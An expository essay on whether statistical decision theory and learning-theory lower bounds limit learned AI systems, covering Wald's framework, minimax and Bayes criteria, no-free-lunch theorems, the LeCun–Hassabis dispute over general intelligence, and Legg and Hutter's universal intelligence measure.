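# Does statistical decision theory bound what learned AI systems can achieve?

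## What statistical decision theory says about the best possible performance

Statistical decision theory studies how to choose an action when the data leave the truth uncertain. The statistician Abraham Wald gave it its general form between 1939 and 1950. Statistical learning theory, a later field, applies many of the same ideas to programs that learn prediction rules from examples. Both fields include lower bounds, which are theorems showing that no procedure in a given class can have an error below a certain value.

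A machine learning system is a procedure that turns data into predictions or actions, so a lower bound applies to it whenever the bound's assumptions hold, however large or well trained the system is. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) used decision theory to argue that present-day machine learning shows no sign of outperforming people at decisions with missing data. Whether this conclusion follows depends on exactly what the theory assumes and proves.

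### Wald's decision problem

*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) begins with four things a decision maker needs before calculating anything: a set of possible actions; a set of situations the decision maker treats as possible, later called the state space; data whose probabilities depend on which situation is the true one; and a loss, a number that measures how bad a given action is in a given situation. A decision rule is any recipe that assigns an action to every possible set of data.

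Wald gives the example of a buyer who must accept or reject a shipment of manufactured parts. The buyer doesn't know what share of the parts is defective, so the state space is the set of all values that share could have. Testing every part would cost too much, so the buyer tests a random sample. The loss is zero for a right decision, and for a wrong one it grows with the distance between the true share and the break-even share, at which accepting and rejecting are equally good.

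Because the data are random, a rule can do well on one sample and badly on the next. Wald therefore judged a rule by its risk, the average loss over all the samples that might have turned up. For a rule $d$, a situation $s$ and data $X$,

$$R(d, s) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[L(d(X), s)\big],$$

where the subscript means that the average uses the probabilities that hold in situation $s$. A rule has a separate risk for each situation, so it gets a whole curve of numbers and no single grade. Wald also added the cost of gathering the data to the risk, because the decision maker in this theory chooses what to observe and when to stop. One could take four measurements, for instance, stop if they clearly point one way, and take five more only if they don't.

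The state space is an input to the mathematics. Wald called it a "datum" of the problem, and Manski, in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), calls both the state space and the measure of welfare subjective. As Dominitz and Manski put it, the theory covers "known unknowns" but not unknown unknowns. They warn that a decision maker who omits real possibilities will discard actions that might have been the best available, while one who includes every imaginable possibility will keep actions that existing knowledge rules out. Any figure for "the best possible performance" therefore depends on the choice of state space.

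### Dominated and admissible rules

One rule dominates another, and is preferable without further judgement, if its risk is no higher in any situation and lower in at least one. Wald compared two rules for deciding, from nine measurements with normally distributed errors of variance 1, whether an unknown quantity lies below zero. One uses the sign of the average and the other uses the sign of the median. If the true value is 0.5, the average is wrong about 7% of the time and the median about 11%. The average also does better at every other value far enough from zero for a mistake to matter, so it dominates. A statistician who worried about occasional wild measurements might still prefer the median, but would then be assuming a larger state space than Wald did.

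Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule dominates it. Avoiding dominated rules is nearly uncontroversial advice, but it is weak. For example, one admissible rule for estimating the probability that a bent coin lands heads is to answer 0.3 without looking at a single flip. If the true probability is 0.3, the rule's error is exactly zero, and no rule that uses the flips can match it there. Almost any problem has many admissible rules, each good in some situations and poor in others. The statistician Thomas Ferguson wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting" (quoted in Dominitz and Manski).

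### Bayes, maximin and minimax regret

To choose among admissible rules, the decision maker has to boil each rule's curve of risks down to one number. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, sets out the main ways of doing so. The Bayes criterion uses a prior, a probability distribution $\pi$ over the possible situations, held before the data are seen, and picks the rule with the lowest average risk:

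$$\min_d \int R(d,s)\, d\pi(s).$$

The maximin criterion, which Wald studied, needs no prior. It picks the rule whose worst case is least bad:

$$\min_d \max_s R(d,s).$$

Economists speak of maximising the minimum welfare and statisticians of minimising the maximum loss, so "maximin" and "minimax" name the same criterion. The best rule under this criterion attains the minimax risk, which is the best guarantee any procedure can give against the worst situation in the state space.

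Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, objected that looking only at the worst situations is too pessimistic. Some situations are bad whatever one does, and they shouldn't dictate the choice. Savage's alternative compares each action with the best action for the same situation and calls the shortfall regret. The minimax-regret criterion is

$$\min_d \max_s \Big[R(d,s) - \min_a L(a,s)\Big].$$

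A made-up example shows how much these can differ. A grower with no data has to choose between two crops before knowing whether the year will be dry or wet.

| | Loss in a dry year | Loss in a wet year | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Crop B | 99 | 50 | 99 | 50 |

Maximin favours crop B because it does one unit better in a dry year, although a dry year is disastrous with either crop. Minimax regret favours crop A, as does the Bayes criterion unless the grower thinks the probability of a dry year is above about 98%. Decision theory does not establish any one of these criteria as correct, and a proof that a procedure is optimal always means that it is optimal by one of them.

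The complete class theorem does give the Bayes criterion a special standing. Wald (1947) gave an early version in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*. He showed that, under weak conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes rule for some prior, some Bayes rule has risk at least as low in every situation. Kasy's lecture notes, *Statistical decision theory* (2026), give a concise modern version. Every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior if the state space is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), decision makers may mix rules at random, and every rule's risk varies continuously with the situation. Under looser conditions, an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules.

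The reason is easiest to see with two possible situations. Each rule can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its risks in the two situations. The admissible rules lie along the lower-left edge of the cloud of points, where lowering one risk means raising the other. Random mixing makes this edge bulge outward, so one can draw a straight line through any point on it with the whole cloud on one side. The slope of that line gives a rate of exchange between the two risks, which is what a prior specifies.

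Where the theorem's conditions hold, a machine-learning procedure is either dominated or equivalent to averaging over situations with some set of weights, even if its designers never thought about priors. An undominated procedure can be improved in some situations only by making it worse in others. The theorem doesn't specify which weights suit the actual world, though, and a procedure whose implicit weights match the world can do far better than a worst-case analysis would suggest.

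### Estimating a coin's bias from 100 flips

In the bent coin example, the probability θ of heads is unknown, we flip the coin $n = 100$ times, and the loss is squared error. The obvious estimate is the share of heads. Its risk is θ(1 − θ)/n, which is largest for a fair coin, where it equals 1/(4n) = 0.0025.

That is not the best possible guarantee. The notes of Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, derive the rule with the lowest worst-case risk, which for $X$ heads is

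$$\frac{X + \sqrt{n}/2}{n + \sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 flips this means adding five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails before taking the share. Seventy heads then give an estimate of 75/110, or about 0.68. The imaginary flips pull every estimate towards one half, which steadies it but introduces a bias, and the number of imaginary flips is such that the two effects offset each other exactly. For a fair coin, the whole risk comes from chance variation. For a coin with θ = 0.9, chance variation contributes about 0.0007 and bias about 0.0013. The total is the same in both cases, and indeed for every θ:

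$$\frac{1}{4(1+\sqrt{n})^2} = \frac{1}{484} \approx 0.0021.$$

The proof that no rule has a lower maximum risk than the one above is short, and most lower bounds in statistics follow its pattern. For any prior, a rule's average risk cannot exceed its maximum risk. So the lowest average risk attainable under that prior is a lower bound on every rule's maximum risk. To get a high bound, one looks for a prior that concentrates on hard situations. Here the beta distribution with both parameters equal to 5, which is bell-shaped and centred on one half, gives a bound of exactly 1/484. The rule above has a maximum risk equal to this bound, so no rule can have a lower maximum risk.

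Which rule is best depends on θ and on the choice of loss. With 100 flips, the minimax rule has a lower risk than the plain share of heads only if θ lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. For a coin with θ = 0.9, the plain share has a risk of 0.0009, less than half that of the minimax rule. With 10,000 flips, the range where the minimax rule does better shrinks to roughly 0.43 to 0.57. Dividing the squared error by θ(1 − θ) gives more weight to errors about very lopsided coins, and under that loss the plain share of heads is the minimax rule, as Hoff notes.

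A procedure can reach a minimax bound and still leave room for improvement. This happens when someone estimates three or more unrelated averages at once from normally distributed data. The ordinary sample averages have the lowest possible worst-case risk for total squared error, but they are inadmissible because some estimators that shrink all the averages towards a common point have lower risk whatever the true values are. The worst-case risk is the same for both because the advantage of shrinking approaches zero only as the true values go to infinity.

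### Where a predictor's error comes from

Most machine learning consists of prediction, and here the general framework takes a more specific form. A predictor receives some inputs, such as a patient's test results, and outputs a guess about something unknown, such as whether the patient has a disease. Its risk is its average loss on new cases. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review the standard way of splitting this up. Write $f^*$ for the best of all possible rules using those inputs, $f_F$ for the best rule within the class $F$ that the learner considers (all networks of a given size, say), $f_n$ for the rule in that class with the lowest average loss on the $n$ training examples, and $\hat f$ for the rule that the training program in fact delivers. Then

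$$R(\hat f) = R(f^*) + [R(f_F) - R(f^*)] + [R(f_n) - R(f_F)] + [R(\hat f) - R(f_n)].$$

Suppose the best conceivable rule misdiagnoses 10% of patients. This error is irreducible. The best rule of a certain simple form misdiagnoses 14%, so restricting the program to that form adds 4 percentage points. The rule of that form that best fits 500 past patients misdiagnoses 17%, so finite data adds 3 points. The program runs out of time before finding that rule and stops at one that misdiagnoses 18%, so limited computation adds 1 point.

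Different changes reduce each of these parts. A larger class of rules lowers the error due to the class. Large enough neural networks can bring that error arbitrarily close to zero for any continuous function on a bounded region, although the classical theorems that show this don't specify how large. Textbooks long taught that a larger class also raises the error from finite data, since more rules can fit the sample by luck. Neal, in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), points out that this tradeoff resembles the better-known one between bias and variance but is distinct from it. More examples lower the error from finite data, and longer or better training usually lowers the error from computation. The error from computation can even be negative, when an unfinished search stops at a rule that does better on new cases than the one a finished search would have found.

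Theorists often leave out computation, although a rule that exists mathematically may be impossible to compute in practice. In two of the three families of analysis that Jiao and colleagues review, the theorems assume that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss. In *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), Manski writes that decision theory had lost momentum by the 1970s because nobody could solve Wald's optimisation problems numerically, except in special cases.

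None of these four parts describes an identification problem, which is a gap in what the data can reveal that remains however much more data of the same kind one collects. Manski recounts that in 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated identification problems from those caused by a limited sample. Koopmans imagined a researcher who knows the probability distribution of the observations perfectly, as if from an infinite sample. Whatever that researcher still can't work out is an identification problem. People who don't answer surveys cause one, since a bigger survey with the same response rate also has more people who didn't answer.

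*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two regions, north and south. All the training records come from the north, where each outcome is a fair coin flip. In the south, a single hidden switch, equally likely to be on or off, determines every outcome. The task is to predict an outcome in the south. Northern records carry no information about the switch, so the forecast stays at fifty-fifty however many are collected. A richer class of rules or a faster computer would not help either. But a single southern record would reveal the switch's setting. Southern outcomes would then be certain, so the uncertainty isn't irreducible in the ordinary sense.

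Young also proved a result for the intermediate case, where the southern outcomes carry some noise and a small fraction η of the training records comes from the south. The uncertainty then does shrink with more data, but the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/η. If one record in ten thousand is southern, a few hundred records will most likely contain none. An identification problem in the strict sense is therefore the extreme case of a common problem, where few of the records bear on the question.

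### Irreducible error depends on the inputs

Irreducible error is the lowest risk that any rule can reach with a given set of inputs. Machine learning papers also call it Bayes error or Bayes risk, although it involves no prior over situations. Researchers estimate it to distinguish, as *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) puts it, "a deficiency of the current model from the inherent difficulty of the task." In nearly all practical cases, irreducible error depends on both the world and the inputs, although the term suggests a fixed property of the world, like the randomness of a die.

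Suppose an event happens in 70% of cases and the available inputs don't distinguish one case from another. The best strategy is to guess every time that it will happen, which is wrong 30% of the time. If the task is to state a probability, a common measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best forecast is 0.7 every time, which scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average. With those inputs, no amount of data or computing power can improve the average result on either task.

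A second signal could split the cases into two equal halves. The event has a probability of 0.95 in one half and 0.45 in the other, so it still happens 70% of the time overall. The best guess is "yes" in the first half, which is wrong in 5% of cases, and "no" in the second, which is wrong in 45%. The average error rate falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The Brier score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55. Both fall because the forecaster has more relevant information, not because the event has become less random.

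The new signal lowers the best possible Brier score by the variance of the probabilities given the signal. Here that is 0.25² = 0.0625, since the probability in each half differs by 0.25 from the overall 0.7. Any signal that changes the probabilities at all therefore lowers the best possible Brier score, but it lowers the best possible error rate only if it also changes the best guess in some cases. For example, a signal that split the cases into halves at 0.85 and 0.55 would bring the best Brier score down to about 0.19 but leave the best error rate at 0.30, because the best guess would still be "yes" in both halves.

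Extra inputs never raise the irreducible error on average, but they can show that a particular case was less certain than it looked. In the example, the cases at 0.45 became harder to predict, while the average improved. *JUCAL* (2026) gives another example, in which a home may look almost certain not to sell based on a few basic features, but learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse can move the probability of a sale close to one half.

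A claim that no system can predict an outcome better than some limit therefore depends on which inputs the system is assumed to have. A new algorithm cannot lower the irreducible error for those inputs, and neither can transforming them, which adds no information. A new sensor or a linked database can lower it by providing information that the existing inputs lack.

Estimates of the limit are vulnerable to the same confusion. One way to estimate irreducible error in image classification is to measure how much people disagree about the labels. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) discusses how this can go wrong with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. The original labels are, in effect, judgements of the full-size photographs. A later set of labels, CIFAR-10H, comes from people who saw the shrunken versions, which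 are harder to make out. Treating their disagreement as uncertainty in the original labels gives an unreasonably high estimate of the lowest achievable error rate.

### From decision theory to learning theory

The calculations so far assume that we know the relevant probabilities, or at least the family they belong to. A learning system usually starts with neither. In the setting Nowak describes in *Statistical Decision and Learning Theory*, the learner has only training examples, each pairing an input with the right answer, and the theory makes no assumption about the form of the probability distribution that generated them.

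It does assume that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed"). In Wald's terms this is a restriction on the state space, which he listed as one frequent choice among several. It rules out a world that changes between training and use, and examples that influence one another. The assumption makes average loss on the training examples an unbiased estimate of average loss on new cases, at least for a rule chosen before seeing those examples.

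A learner, however, looks through many rules and keeps the one that fits best, and among many rules some will fit by luck. Learning theory's basic move is to bound the luck for all the rules at once. For one fixed rule with losses between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of the training average being off by more than ε is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For a finite class of $|F|$ rules, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most $|F|$ times as large. Setting this total equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the following guarantee for the rule $f_n$ that fits the training data best. With probability at least 1 − δ,

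$$R(f_n) \le R(f_F) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log|F| + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Following a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, Nowak calls a rule with such a guarantee "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to δ, the chance of drawing a misleading training set, and "approximately" refers to the gap between the learned rule and the best one in the class.

With a million candidate rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.06. Squaring the number of rules, to a trillion, raises this bound only to about 0.08, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. The formula can also be solved for the sample complexity, which is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy. With a million rules, about 350,000 examples are enough to reduce the gap to 0.01.

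The formula is an upper bound on error that holds for every distribution that could have produced the examples. It shows that a given number of examples is enough, but not that a learner with fewer must fail. Showing that requires a lower bound on the error, which takes a separate proof. The guarantee also doesn't cover irreducible error or error due to the choice of class. If every rule in $F$ is bad, the learner will reliably find one of the least bad rules.

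### What a limit assumes

A lower bound can be mathematically correct and still have no bearing on a given machine, in part because of the set of situations it covers. Hoff shows that when estimating an average from normally distributed data, every estimator has infinite worst-case risk if the state space places no limit on the noise. This is true even of the sample average, which scientists use every day with good results.

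Procedures can also take advantage of situations that are easier than the worst case. Hodges' estimator, another of Hoff's examples, equals the sample average unless that average is very close to zero, when it equals exactly zero. If the true mean is zero, the estimator's error nearly vanishes as the data accumulate, falling far below the minimax value. But its error is much larger when the true mean is close to zero but not equal to it. This trade-off may be worthwhile for someone who has good reason to expect means of exactly zero.

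Other bounds cover only some kinds of learner. The Cramér–Rao bound sets a minimum variance for any unbiased estimator, meaning one whose estimates are right on average. For 100 flips of a fair coin, that minimum is 0.0025, and the plain share of heads achieves it. The minimax rule, with its imaginary flips, has a risk of 0.0021 for the same coin. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the minimax rule is biased, but an engineer who took 0.0025 as the limit for every estimator would have stopped looking too early.

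A bound proved for one set of inputs, or for examples drawn independently from an unchanging source, may not apply once a system gets a new kind of measurement or can choose its own observations. Whether a claimed limit applies to a learned system therefore depends on what the limit assumes about the situations that can arise, the data the system will have, and the learner itself.

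## Proofs that no learner can be general

Some theorems appear to show that no learning system can be good at everything. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. People have used it to argue that a general-purpose learning machine is impossible, and it came up in a public quarrel between two prominent figures in AI in 2025. The theorem is correct, but how it applies to real machines depends on its state space, which contains every possible relation between inputs and answers, and on the weight it gives each relation.

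### Eight kinds of oatmeal

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible kinds. Every kind is either tasty (T) or not (N). A learner sees the labels of some kinds and has to predict the rest.

Suppose a learner has seen five kinds, all tasty. Three kinds remain, and there are eight ways to label them. The table lists all eight, with the mistakes of two learners, one that expects the pattern to continue and predicts TTT, and one that expects it to reverse and predicts NNN.

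| True labels of the three unseen kinds | Mistakes when predicting TTT | Mistakes when predicting NNN |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 3 |
| TTN | 1 | 2 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 2 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 1 |
| NNN | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both learners average 1.5 mistakes out of three, an error rate of 50%, and so does every other learner. Whatever three labels a learner predicts, one completion matches them all, three differ in one place, three in two, and one in all three. This is true whatever the five labels already seen are, so the average error rate is also 50% over all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds.

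The general theorem covers any finite set of inputs and any training set that leaves some of them out. If every possible labelling has equal weight, all learners have the same average error on the unseen inputs. With $k$ possible labels this error is $(k-1)/k$. The proof that Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* rests on one observation. For an unseen input $x$ and any label $y$,

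$$P\big(f(x)=y \mid \text{the labels seen}\big) = P\big(f(x)=y\big) = \frac{1}{k}.$$

The training data carry no information about the unseen labels, so no way of using the data can help.

### What the equal weights assume

If the completion TTT instead has a probability of one half and the other seven share the remaining half equally, the learner that predicts TTT has an expected error rate of about 29%, and the one that predicts NNN about 71%. They tied before only because all eight completions had equal weights.

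Equal weights amount to certainty that the past is no guide to anything new, so they aren't a neutral way to express ignorance. Lattimore and Hutter point out that equal weights would make a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. In a 1995 critique that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, Rao and co-authors called this assumption the definition of "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". We should expect all learners to do equally well in such a universe.

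Wolpert doesn't claim that we live in one. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weights as a tool for proving results about other cases. The main such result is a formula for a learner's expected loss on unseen inputs, given training data $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid d] = \sum_{f,\,h} P(f \mid d)\; P(h \mid d)\; M_d(f,h).$$

Here $P(f \mid d)$ is the probability, given the data $d$, that the true relation in the world is $f$, $P(h \mid d)$ is the probability that the learner chooses the hypothesis $h$, and $M_d(f,h)$ is the loss from choosing $h$ when the true relation is $f$. Only $P(h \mid d)$ depends on the learner. A learner does well to the extent that its guesses match the relations that actually occur, so no property of the learner alone can make it good.

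One of Wolpert's examples concerns cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data, testing several methods on it and keeping the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible relations, the two practices perform equally well. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would use anti-cross-validation, and takes this as a sign that scientists share a prior that nobody has managed to write down.

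Wolpert argues that it isn't enough to point out that the real world isn't uniform, because a non-uniform world could favour any learner, including a perverse one. The user of a particular method still has to show that the world favours that method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof falls instead on anyone who claims that all learners are equivalent, since that claim needs a reason for the equal weights, and they find none in Wolpert's work. They also doubt that the idea of an objective probability distribution from which the universe draws learning problems makes sense. I think the theorem supports Wolpert's narrower claim that mathematics alone can't rank learners, but gives no evidence that learners perform equally well in practice.

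Another version, from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, concerns the worst case instead of an equally weighted average. If a learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, some labelling exists for which its expected error over all inputs is at least 25%, although another learner would get that labelling entirely right. Like the lower bound for the bent coin, the proof relies on the worst case being at least as bad as the average. Averaged over all labellings, the learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, and when all inputs are equally likely, the unseen ones make up at least half of the total, so the average error is at least 25%. The learner that succeeds may be one that gives this labelling whatever data it sees.

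No learner that works from data alone can succeed on every problem. Every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

None of this contradicts the guarantee that learning theory gives for every distribution. With a million candidate rules and 10,000 examples, it guarantees the learner an error rate within about 0.06 of the best candidate's. But if a billion equally likely inputs had random labels, even the best of a million fixed rules would almost certainly be wrong about 49.99% of the time, so the learner would meet the guarantee and still be useless.

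### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory.

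Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it has to learn. But he wrote that a general system could in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and AI foundation models are approximately such systems.

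This reply conflates the ability to carry out a computation with the ability to learn it from examples. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any computation if someone supplies the program. Working out the right program from examples is much harder, and no computable learner can do it in every case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a 1963 proof of this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones, one can build a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program is wrong every time. Yet the sequence is computable, because running the program and flipping its answers generates it, so another program can predict it perfectly. Hassabis's claim therefore holds for what a system could compute if given the program, but not for what it could infer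 from data.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed the other side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They require a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and find that the popular ones all fail. They reject definitions that cover every computable task as infeasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, and definitions limited to what people can do as inconsistent, because that range isn't general. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

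The theorem supports less of this than they suggest. It rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable task, but it applies to all tasks together and has no consequences for a restricted set of tasks that have something in common. Human tasks are such a set, and so are the useful tasks in the proposed replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer that replacement to a definition of AGI based on human abilities. The objection to the human-based definition is only that "general" is the wrong word for it.

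Goldfeder and colleagues also make a separate argument from resources. A system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist should win. This assumes that work on one task does little for the others. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for capacity. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is better evidence for specialisation than the theorem is.

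They reply to Hassabis that, with finite memory and time, people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is true, but the fraction counts every function equally, and nearly all of them are random tables that nobody would want to learn. Majumdar (2026) states the underlying issue more exactly in *The Relativity of AGI*. Majumdar scores a system by its average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, under stated resource limits, and argues that without such a distribution a claim of AGI is undefined rather than false.

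Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make a system stop qualifying as an AGI. This is because the definition uses pass marks, and a system near a pass mark can drop below it after a tiny change. The effect on the average score is still small. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the probability from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01.

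### Why some learners work in practice

Every learner needs a bias, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods don't have a fixed one, because the user supplies it. Bayesian learning takes a prior as well as data, and choosing the rule that best fits the examples requires a class of rules to choose from. They call such methods model-dependent, and argue that to justify them we should ask only that they do as well as possible relative to the model they receive. Learning theory can prove this kind of result. For instance, it can show that choosing the best-fitting rule in a suitable class is better than choosing the worst-fitting one, without assuming anything about the universe at large.

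This justifies the method but not the model. Once an engineer has fixed the architecture, the training procedure and everything else, the result again depends only on the data, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it. In practice, the person who picks the model uses knowledge of the problem, such as that nearby pixels in a photograph tend to belong to the same object. Whether one model can work for many different problems depends on those problems.

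Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, collected evidence on the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program, in a given programming language, that outputs them. Regular data have short programs, but a random string of a million bits almost never does. The chance that it can be output by a program at least 100 bits shorter than itself is at most $2^{-99}$. Weighting all labellings equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on labels that can barely be compressed.

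A trained network can be used to test whether real labels are like this. If the network usually gives the right label a high probability, one can store the labels as a short code plus a description of the network. Suppose a million yes-or-no labels take 300,000 bits to encode this way and the network itself takes 200,000. The total is half the million bits that random labels would need, and the chance of saving that much by luck is negligible. Goldblum and colleagues did this with real tables of data and with the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in most cases the labels took far fewer bits than random ones would.

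They then looked for the same preference in the learners. They took tables with no spatial structure, including data on advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged the numbers into pictures, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned, and a theorem accounted for most of their accuracy on new cases. It states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ satisfies

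$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples and $K_p(h)$ is the length of the rule's shortest description in a suitable code. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe can do at most about 0.06 worse on new cases than in training. For a rule that takes 100,000 bits, the allowance is 0.59, which is nearly worthless. Goldblum and colleagues also found that the language model GPT-3 favoured number sequences with short descriptions, and that language models with random, untrained weights did so too.

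An engineer also doesn't have to pick the right learner for each problem by hand, because one system can contain a thousand trained models and select among them using held-back examples. With 10,000 such examples, the formula for finite classes gives 95% confidence that the selected model's error rate is at most about 0.05 above that of the best of the thousand.

These experiments are the best answer to the claim that no-free-lunch results rule out broad learners, because they use data that learners actually encounter. But they don't cover everything a learner might encounter. People tend to collect a dataset when they expect to find a pattern in it, so published datasets probably make the world look more regular than it is.

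### Universal intelligence and Occam's razor

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a measure of intelligence that builds in a preference for simplicity. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the notation used for decision problems, the score of an agent $a$ is

$$\Upsilon(a) = \sum_{s} 2^{-K(s)}\, V(a,s),$$

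where the sum runs over all computable environments $s$, $V(a,s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $s$, and $K(s)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $s$. If one environment needs a program ten bits longer than another, it counts about a thousand times less. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so one can only approximate the score.

Dominitz and Manski point out that this definition has the form of the Bayes criterion. The weights $2^{-K(s)}$ act as a prior over situations, and the most intelligent agent is the one with the highest average welfare under that prior. Because these weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem for equal weights doesn't apply. An agent can also score well while failing in most environments, since a finite number of them carry nearly all the weight. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore too quick to dismiss the definition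 on the ground that no finite system could be strong in every computable environment.

The conclusion then depends on the prior. Legg and Hutter defend theirs with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Wolpert regards such priors as consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem but unsupported, because those who use them assume that the world favours short programs and then show that learners which prefer short programs do well. Dominitz and Manski, whose main concern is decisions with missing data, object that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely to be real. They note that scientists find simple and complex things side by side, as when particles combine into planets and people into nations. They also ask why a scientist should select a single hypothesis when several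 fit the evidence.

That last complaint doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter, whose measure includes every environment and only varies their weights. The measure also has to favour simpler environments to some extent. There are infinitely many environments but only finitely many programs of any given length, so probabilities that add up to one must approach zero as the programs get longer. But this doesn't determine how fast the probabilities should fall, or which of two fairly short programs should get more weight. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, since almost any particular environment has a very short program in some language. So I think Dominitz and Manski are right on the central point that the prior is an assumption about the world, and that calling it Occam's razor doesn't justify it.

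Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023, published version 2025) defends the razor without that assumption, treating simplicity as a means to an end. A simple model here is a small class of rules, or more generally one with limited capacity to fit arbitrary data. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula for finite classes guarantees that the best-fitting rule in a class of 100 is within about 0.13 of the best in the class. For a class of $2^{500}$ rules the figure is 0.84, which guarantees almost nothing. A learner that starts with the smaller class therefore has better assurance of getting close to the best result available to it, whether or not the truth is simple.

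Dominitz and Manski quote Sterkenburg's conclusion that this is "an honest epistemic justification", and they accept that arguments in machine learning rest on such practical grounds rather than on a belief that simple hypotheses are more often true. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Sterkenburg's argument gives a reason to limit the class of rules when data are scarce, but it doesn't guarantee that the class contains a good rule. Sterkenburg says that a learning method can be justified relative to the model it uses, but that no model is justified absolutely. For the same reason, the argument can't justify Legg and Hutter's prior, which concerns how probable environments are, not how reliably a learner can choose among rules.

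### A proof about learning human behaviour

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, avoid the problem of irrelevant functions by dealing only with human behaviour. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems, and no model of the kinds we can build will capture their behaviour. But a machine with an imperfect model of people may still be capable. In decision theory, a rule needs only a low loss, which it may achieve without reproducing the system it deals with. People, for example, get along with one another without an exact model of anyone's brain.

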